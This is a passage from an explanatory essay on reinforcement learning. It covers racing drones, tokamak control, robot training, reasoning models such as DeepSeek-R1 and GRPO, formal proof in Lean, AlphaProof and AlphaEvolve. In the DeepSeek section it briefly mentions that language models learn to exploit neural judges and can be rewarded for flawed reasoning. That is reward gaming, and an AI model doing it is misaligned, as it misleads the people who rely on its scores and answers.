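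"Objective, not method" is a slightly too simple explanation, because classical optimal control can't optimise the progress objective at all. A large part of reinforcement learning's advantage is therefore that it accepts objectives that suit the task better. Song and colleagues describe all three objectives, including progress towards a gate, as stand-ins for lap time. *Race to Recovery* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has also overtaken model predictive control in driving at the limit of a vehicle's handling, although its example of superhuman car racing comes from a video game, Gran Turismo.

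### The races of 2025 and 2026

Swift had raced on its builders' track. In April 2025, an independent competition in Abu Dhabi gave every team the same drone, which had a single camera and no external positioning system. MonoRace, the entry from Delft University of Technology, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its policy, a tiny network with three layers of 64 units, directly sets each motor's power 500 times a second.

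MonoRace finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents recorded no time. The fastest human time listed in the knockout was 19.71 seconds. In the final, neither drone recorded a time, and MonoRace presumably won by getting further. MonoRace was clearly faster than the humans, but the heats give much less evidence that it was more reliable.

Bahnam and colleagues found that lap times in their simulator closely predicted real ones. Simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. In sharp turns, for example, the forces exceeded what the drone's accelerometer could measure, and the false readings caused several crashes. The team fixed this by switching to accelerations calculated from its equations whenever they differed too much from the measured ones.

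The team also had to change the reward. An early policy flew by switching the motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum power, which overheated them. The simulator didn't model overheating, so training didn't discourage this. The team first penalised low motor commands, which didn't work very well, and then got better results by penalising large changes in the commands.

In the next contest, in January 2026, the human world champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute 5–4 when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, explains in Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* that Kim could recover after a crash and her team's drone could not. She adds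 that unfamiliar lighting can interfere with its camera. Kaufmann and colleagues had listed both weaknesses for Swift in 2023.

These drones also knew the track. In the AI Grand Prix, a contest without human pilots run by the American defence company Anduril, teams aren't told exactly where the gates will be. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that 3,000 teams entered. One drone flew into the first gate at full speed. A Czech team reached the ten-team final with a drone that found one gate, flew carefully through it, and only then looked for the next.

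### Plasma in a tokamak

Researchers working towards fusion power use tokamaks, ring-shaped vessels with magnetic fields that hold plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to lose electrons. The plasma's shape affects how well it holds its heat, and some useful shapes are unstable. Engineers normally combine several controllers and have to redesign much of the system for each new shape.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one neural network for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. For each experiment, a designer listed targets, such as the plasma's current, position and outline, and combined them into a single reward. During training, a run ended with a penalty if the network broke an operating limit. Degrave and colleagues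 recommend specifying as little as possible, so that the network can find its own way to meet the targets.

The researchers who trained the plasma controller used both remedies from drone racing: they fitted models of the power supplies and sensors to data from the real machine, and they varied the plasma's pressure, resistivity and current profile during training. They also knew where their simulator was unreliable, so they used rewards and ended training episodes early to keep the policy out of those conditions.

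The policies ran on the tokamak without further training, although a conventional controller formed the plasma first. In a test of basic manoeuvres, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, well within the aims of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Other policies produced several shapes of scientific interest. One kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Its reward specified where the plasmas should be and that their currents should rise, but not what shape they should take. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but with far more work, so their main claim is that stating the goal saves engineering effort.

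Later work has relied more on simulators learned from data. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller on a model built from past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They rewarded high plasma pressure as long as the model predicted a low risk of a tearing instability, which can end an experiment abruptly. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, used a learned model to plan how to shut a plasma down safely.

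### Why household robots still learn from people

General-purpose robots in 2025 and 2026 still learn to handle objects mainly by imitating human demonstrations, which an operator records by repeatedly guiding the robot's arms through a task by remote control. In 2025, the American company Figure trained the first version of its manipulation system on about 500 hours of such recordings. But it trained the same robots to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. Walking has a reward that a computer can easily calculate, based on whether the robot moves at the requested speed and stays upright, and simulators model rigid legs on hard floors well.

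Folding a shirt is much harder to simulate, because cloth bends in countless ways and small errors in friction change where it ends up. Practising on real shirts is slow. MonoRace needed "millions of tries", according to Guido de Croon, one of its builders, in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. At three minutes a shirt, a million tries would take one robot almost six years, and someone would have to crumple the shirt again after each one. A robot learning to load a dishwasher by trial and error would also break a lot of plates. Folding is also harder to score than racing, because no formula measures whether a shirt is neatly folded as exactly as a program can measure the distance to a gate.

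Developers have therefore begun to add reinforcement learning after training on demonstrations. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described robots that practised making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned from these marks to estimate how close the robot was to finishing, and training favoured the actions that had brought it closer. On the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

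Narrower tasks need less help. In 2024 Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had robot arms practise tasks such as plugging a memory module into a computer's circuit board. The arms succeeded almost every time after one to two and a half hours of physical practice. A module is either in its slot or not, so a network trained on labelled pictures could supply the reward automatically. The robots still started from a small set of human demonstrations, and an operator corrected them during training.

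## How far can checked answers take language models beyond human text?

Language models, like household robots, first imitate people and then practise, but they have far more human behaviour to imitate. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. It learns what someone would probably write next, even when that is false.

The second stage changes the objective. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes a solution to a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful solutions more likely. The program may compare a number with the known answer or run the model's code on a set of tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as the dominant way to produce reasoning models, which write at length before they answer.

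### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model, but OpenAI kept most of its method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, and explained how it had trained the model. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion weights, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages and e-books (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

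Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step for their first model, R1-Zero. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried, and they noted that written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them.

The model earned an accuracy reward if its final answer was correct, and an equally weighted format reward if it put its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning said. The maths questions all had a definite final answer, because a program can't reliably check a proof unless it is written formally. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges.

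Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts. It took a little over eight days on 512 chips, and Guo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $200,000, not counting the base model. They tracked accuracy on AIME 2024, an American contest for strong high-school students whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent.

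The solutions also grew longer, because longer ones were more often right. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as the model went back over its own work more often. Guo and colleagues stress that nobody had taught it to do so. But they also report that the base model had been trained on much mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and on some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. The base model could probably already recheck its work, and further training made it do so more often because doing so led to more correct answers.

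Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1, which therefore can't have learned from the output of reasoning models. After similar training, it scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version its makers had tuned in the usual way.

### What a group of attempts teaches

DeepSeek's learning algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question with one another. If the attempts earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, each attempt i gets an *advantage*

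Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much a single update can change the model. A penalty also discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, much as AlphaStar's penalty discouraged departures from human play. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it began over a long run.

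Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and count only the accuracy reward, which is 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
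| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. If no attempt is correct, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

As with Michie's matchboxes, the advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a good step in a failed solution becomes less likely and a mistake in one that succeeds by luck becomes more likely. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a model can keep receiving rewards while relying on incorrect steps.

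Questions that the model never gets right are a bigger problem. If it solves a question once in a hundred tries, about 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If it solves it once in ten thousand, only about one group in 600 will. Like the Generals.io agent, the model needs a way to reach its first successes, and training on human text provides one. A model that started from random weights, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would be sampling from 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences, almost all of them gibberish.

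This kind of training therefore depends heavily on the quality of the base model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* proves that it can fail to learn even very simple combinations of steps when the base model is poor, because correct early steps don't lead to a correct answer often enough. In practice, Guo and colleagues found no meaningful gain on AIME in early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, and saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (October 2026) still lists groups of attempts with no correct solution as a fundamental limitation of the method.

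### The human data that DeepSeek put back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single solution. The base model had learned from both languages, and the reward didn't depend on which one R1-Zero used. R1-Zero was also poor at writing and following instructions, which its rewards hardly covered.

For R1, Guo and colleagues reintroduced some human data. They took correct solutions by R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a natural, conversational style, and used these as examples for another model to rewrite more. People then checked the results. The base model learned to imitate a few thousand of these solutions before reinforcement learning began. The team also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Later they trained the model on about 600,000 further solutions from an intermediate version of R1 and about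 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. They then used learned judges to reward helpful and harmless answers.

| | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General questions (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model after imitating the rewritten solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Imitation alone made the model much better at following instructions but left it well behind R1-Zero on AIME, and reinforcement learning then brought it level. The final R1 scored barely higher than R1-Zero on AIME and lower on a Chinese olympiad (78.8 per cent against 88.1). The language reward slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model. Guo and colleagues say they rewrote the solutions mainly because the product's users prefer reasoning they can follow. So the added human data mostly served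 goals that the original reward had left out.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Training clearly raised R1-Zero's score, but researchers disagree about whether it taught the model to solve new kinds of problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate a model's reliability from what it can do at all. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt therefore has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256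 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models of 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, their base models caught up and overtook them. On one set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. They also followed a 7-billion-weight model through training and tested it on maths problems it had not practised:

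| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Their explanation is that the base model supplies all the attempts. An attempt very unlike its usual output is nearly always nonsense and earns no reward, so training favours solutions the model already tended to produce. *Distillation*, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did raise the whole curve. In these experiments, imitation added new methods while reinforcement learning only selected among existing ones, which is the opposite of what people usually conclude from AlphaGo Zero.

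Guessing seriously complicates the AIME results. The answers run from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times, the most attempts Yue and colleagues allowed, would solve about 64 per cent of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the easily guessed problems, read the base model's solutions to the hardest ones left, and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. So guessing doesn't fully account for the result, but AIME scores from large numbers of attempts are weak evidence on their own.

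In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of 500 maths problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out habits that the model already had. The method did not work on Llama, Meta's family of models, so conclusions drawn from one family may not apply to others.

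Other studies have found that reinforcement learning does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was sound and its answer was right, and the trained model then stayed ahead of its base model even when both had many attempts at each problem. In Nvidia's ProRL project, researchers trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It solved some problems that its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given, and it gained most where the starting model was weakest. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the reinforcement learning didn't start from human text alone. Yue and colleagues stopped their run at 450 steps and leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model.

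The distinction between ability and reliability also breaks down for long problems. If a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the long one about 21 per cent of the time. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that it would never have solved in practice.

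### Help with problems just out of reach

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around the all-wrong groups. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to solve each one. From those it solved only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all, they picked the ones closest to what it could already solve. A stronger teacher model wrote worked solutions to these. The first model imitated the solutions, then practised with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. It went through three rounds of this, each with only 20 to 43 teacher solutions.

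Across five models and three sets of maths problems, ordinary training lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 0.5 points relative to the base model, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

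The average of −0.5 combines large changes in both directions. Ordinary training lowered one Llama score by 18.2 points and raised one Qwen score by 24.4, a larger gain than the curriculum produced in the same case. Two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

One of the starting scores looks wrong. A distilled DeepSeek model scored zero on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7 per cent with 256 attempts, when 256 random guesses would give about 23 per cent. DeepSeek reports about 86 per cent for the same model on a single attempt. Most likely, the test cut off the model's long solutions before it reached an answer. If so, some of the curriculum's gain may come from learning to finish sooner. Cai and colleagues also changed the choice of problems at the same time as they added the teacher's solutions, so the comparison can't show how much the teacher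 contributed. But their results fit the theory of GRPO well, because even a small increase in the chance of success gives the algorithm something to reinforce.

All these studies used models small enough for a university to train, mostly with a few hundred training steps and a limit on the length of each solution. Leading companies train much larger models for much longer, often on tasks where the model can run code, see the result and try again. Guo and colleagues found that training which failed on small models worked on large ones, so the small-model results may not carry over. Outsiders would need a frontier system's base model to repeat Yue and colleagues' test on it, and most companies don't release theirs.

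### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero practised on about 80,000 questions, mostly from exams, contests and websites. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which involved some of the researchers from the pass@k study, aimed to remove this human input by having a single model invent problems and then solve them.

Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and its output. For instance, a program might add up the digits of a number, so the input 472 gives the output 13. The model gets two of the three parts and has to supply the third. In one kind of problem, it predicts the output. In another, it finds an input that produces a given output, so any number whose digits add up to 13 would be correct. In the third, it writes the program from examples and a short description. Running the program provides the correct answer, so no person needs to know it.

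The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a problem it earns

1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1, and nothing if s is exactly 0 or 1

where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, a problem it solves twice earns 0.75, one it solves seven times earns 0.125, and one it never solves earns nothing. The reward therefore favours the hardest problems that the model can still sometimes solve. Self-play gives a Go program something similar, because its opponent is always about as strong as it is.

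Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight programming model on problems it invented. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent in mathematics, which was not part of this training. Its overall average was 50.4 per cent, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on human-written problems. In mathematics alone, however, several models trained on human-written maths problems scored higher, reaching up to 45.8 per cent. For a Llama model, training on invented problems added 3.2 points overall, while training on human-written maths problems added 4.5.

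Bigger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Learning to invent better problems contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model to solve problems but not to write them, its average score was just 1.4 points lower than with training on both. So the base model could already write useful exercises when asked.

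Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea without Python in a later system, R-Zero. They had one copy of a model pose maths questions in ordinary language and another copy answer them. With no program to compute the correct answer, they treated the second copy's most frequent answer as correct. Scores improved at first, but as the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. An exact evaluator seems to matter more than who writes the problems.

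"Zero data" means much less for these systems than for AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. R1-Zero used no worked solutions after its first stage of training, and Absolute Zero also used no outside problems. But both started with a model already trained on a large part of what people have put online. Absolute Zero also relied on an existing programming language, three types of task and a set of prompts devised by Zhao and colleagues, and one short starting program that returned its input. All of these were necessary except the starting program, which Zhao and colleagues say the model could have learned without.

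### Is human text a start, a shortcut or a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton think human text limits what a system can learn. In their essay on experience, they suggest that a model trained on human thought from five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. To get from one explanation to the other, people had to make predictions, run experiments and see what happened. Silver and Sutton think a system that only imitates human writing can't do that.

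Sutton put it more strongly in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, so events never prove it wrong. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it always has been in practice because researchers get attached to it.

Verifiable rewards partly meet this objection, because a wrong answer now has a consequence if a program can check it. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because a system can work out what follows from its assumptions without learning how the world behaves. That seems right, but it doesn't cover programming, where running the model's code on a real computer tests whether it works.

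Guo and colleagues are much more optimistic about language models. They believe that base models have great potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable evaluator and enough computing power will bring it out. They expect machines to surpass people at any task with such an evaluator, however hard people find it. Results in mathematics already support this, since systems built on language models have proved theorems that no person had proved. This doesn't strictly contradict Yue and colleagues, because a base model might produce such a proof once in some astronomical number of attempts, but a limit that high has little practical importance.

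Many researchers who agree with Sutton that imitation isn't enough still see human text as a good way to begin. In a December 2024 talk, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders, called data the fossil fuel of AI because there is only one internet and developers have nearly used it up. Even so, human text can still help developers find its replacement. Andrej Karpathy, Sutskever's former colleague at OpenAI, compares training on text to a crude version of evolution. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because it inherits most of what it needs from evolution, and a language model likewise begins its practice with abilities it gained from text.

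Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that a system can do without pre-training. The best precedent is AlphaGo Zero. But even random play in Go ends in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from in its first hour. For a system with no pre-training, people or programs would have to build environments that reward its first clumsy successes and get harder as it improves.

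It would also have to learn to talk to people, and it wouldn't learn English from self-play alone, just as DORA didn't learn how people play Diplomacy that way. It could learn English by interacting with people, as children do, but much of that learning would still be imitation of how people speak.

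## What have automatic checks produced in mathematics and algorithm design?

DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero depended on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through a faulty argument still earned the full reward. In much of mathematics, people want the argument itself. Most mathematicians believe the Riemann hypothesis, for example, but they are still looking for a proof.

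Mathematics suits automatic search because an answer can be very hard to find and easy to check. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them by long multiplication in a few minutes. When answers are this easy to check, a program can be wrong nearly every time and still be useful, as long as it makes enough guesses.

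Proofs are harder to check than products because authors leave steps for readers to fill in. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied it for four years and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, which took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

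### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out each step in a language that a computer can check. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean displays the known facts, a = 2m and b = 2n, and the goal, to find a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. The user then enters commands called *tactics*. One tactic supplies k = m + n, which changes the goal to 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Another proves this equation by routine algebra, which completes the proof.

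Tactics are complicated programs and may contain bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them to be correct. It uses them to assemble a complete proof in a much simpler language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks the result. In this language, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel accepts the function's result as a proof of B only if the function is applied to a proof of A. Applying it to a proof of something else is an error, like taking the square root of a word in a programming language. The kernel checks a proof of any length by making many small comparisons like this one between what a function requires and what it is given.

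The kernel can have bugs too, and programmers have found at least one that mattered. They have therefore written several kernels in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them, as Hindustan Times explains.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean but leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a hard theorem easy would be more dangerous,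 because the wrong statement would then have a valid proof.

Some statements are much harder to check by eye. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. People can also misread what a piece of code covers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

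### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. The position is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a proof step called a tactic. Each move subtracts a point, so shorter proofs score higher. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores the promising ones. Some tactics split a goal into several, such as one case for even numbers and one for odd. All of them must be proved, so the search values the position by the hardest one.

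A prover needs a supply of statements to prove, whereas a Go program can start every game from the same empty board. People had formalised far too few statements, so DeepMind trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced about 80 million statements, according to Dong-A Ilbo. Some of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still an exact statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or refute. In an exam, a mistranslation would mean solving the wrong problem, so experts translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand.

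AlphaProof kept learning while it worked on the hardest problems. A language model wrote millions of variants of each problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on those it could solve until it could solve the original. Some variants are easy enough to provide a first success, which helps avoid the stall that DeepSeek's algorithm reaches when every attempt fails.

AlphaProof solved three of the six olympiad problems, including one that only 5 of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point below gold. But AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

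In 2025 DeepMind entered a general reasoning model, Gemini Deep Think, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems within the time limit, earning a gold-medal score. An OpenAI model matched that score the same summer. The mathematician Eom Sang-il told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof was slow partly because it had to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library, whereas Deep Think could cite known theorems as mathematicians do. Deep Think relied more on people than AlphaProof did. DeepMind gave it a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems, and human graders had to mark its proofs because no program could check them.

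The two systems attempted different problems a year apart, so their scores don't show that ordinary language is the better medium. Formal proof has also become much faster since then. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

### Searching for algorithms

Multiplying two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, seems to take four multiplications: ac, bd, ad and bc. But

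(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc

so three are enough, at the price of a few extra additions. Thinking of this takes some ingenuity, while checking it takes one line of algebra.

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen similarly showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method first on the blocks and then to multiply each pair of blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

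DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for matrix multiplication algorithms into a game. The position is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products are still missing from the answer. Each move chooses one multiplication, subtracts its contribution from the table, and lowers the score by one point. If every entry in the table reaches zero, the moves form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move. AlphaTensor learned by AlphaZero's method, without starting from human algorithms. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

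DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches over computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores any candidate. A language model proposes changes to the code, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones go into the model's next prompts. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for algorithms. The improved program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, and therefore also of real numbers, with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method uses. The saving compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix. For matrices with 4,096 rows, Strassen's method takes about 13.8 billion multiplications and AlphaEvolve's about 12.2 billion.

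In November 2025, a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao reported trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most and improved on it in some. Lee Kyu-hwan, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told Dong-A Ilbo that such a system can be wrong eight times out of ten and still lead to new research, because its programs are easy to check.

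Search has also produced a better rule for reinforcement learning. Such a rule determines how an agent changes after it sees the results of its actions, and until recently people designed all the leading ones. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network, separate from the agent's, as the rule. It takes in the agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents trained with this rule on many games, while the researchers adjusted the rule's weights to increase the agents' rewards. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, beat the hand-designed ones on 57 Atari games, including the one MuZero uses. It also beat them on a set of games not used to develop it, so its advantage wasn't limited to Atari. Oh and colleagues still chose the rule's inputs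 and the kind of output it would give.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only 38,263. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the zeros of his zeta function, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. Roughly, a zero with real part β makes the count of primes up to x swing by about x^β. Riemann's hypothesis is that every zero, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. If so, the errors never grow much beyond √x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

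On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper.

The statement he proved was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which fits on one line: if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the first number of that form is −2, as it should be. The same convention causes the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem.

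Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, unaltered. Several independent kernels accepted the proof, one of them in 28 minutes with 80 parallel processes. Two of the kernels come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument if set theory is sound. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), six kernels accepted that version too.

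Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. In the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but now one can exist without that understanding, and Persiflage sees no reason to throw a correct proof away.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

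The argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to use this method on the primes.

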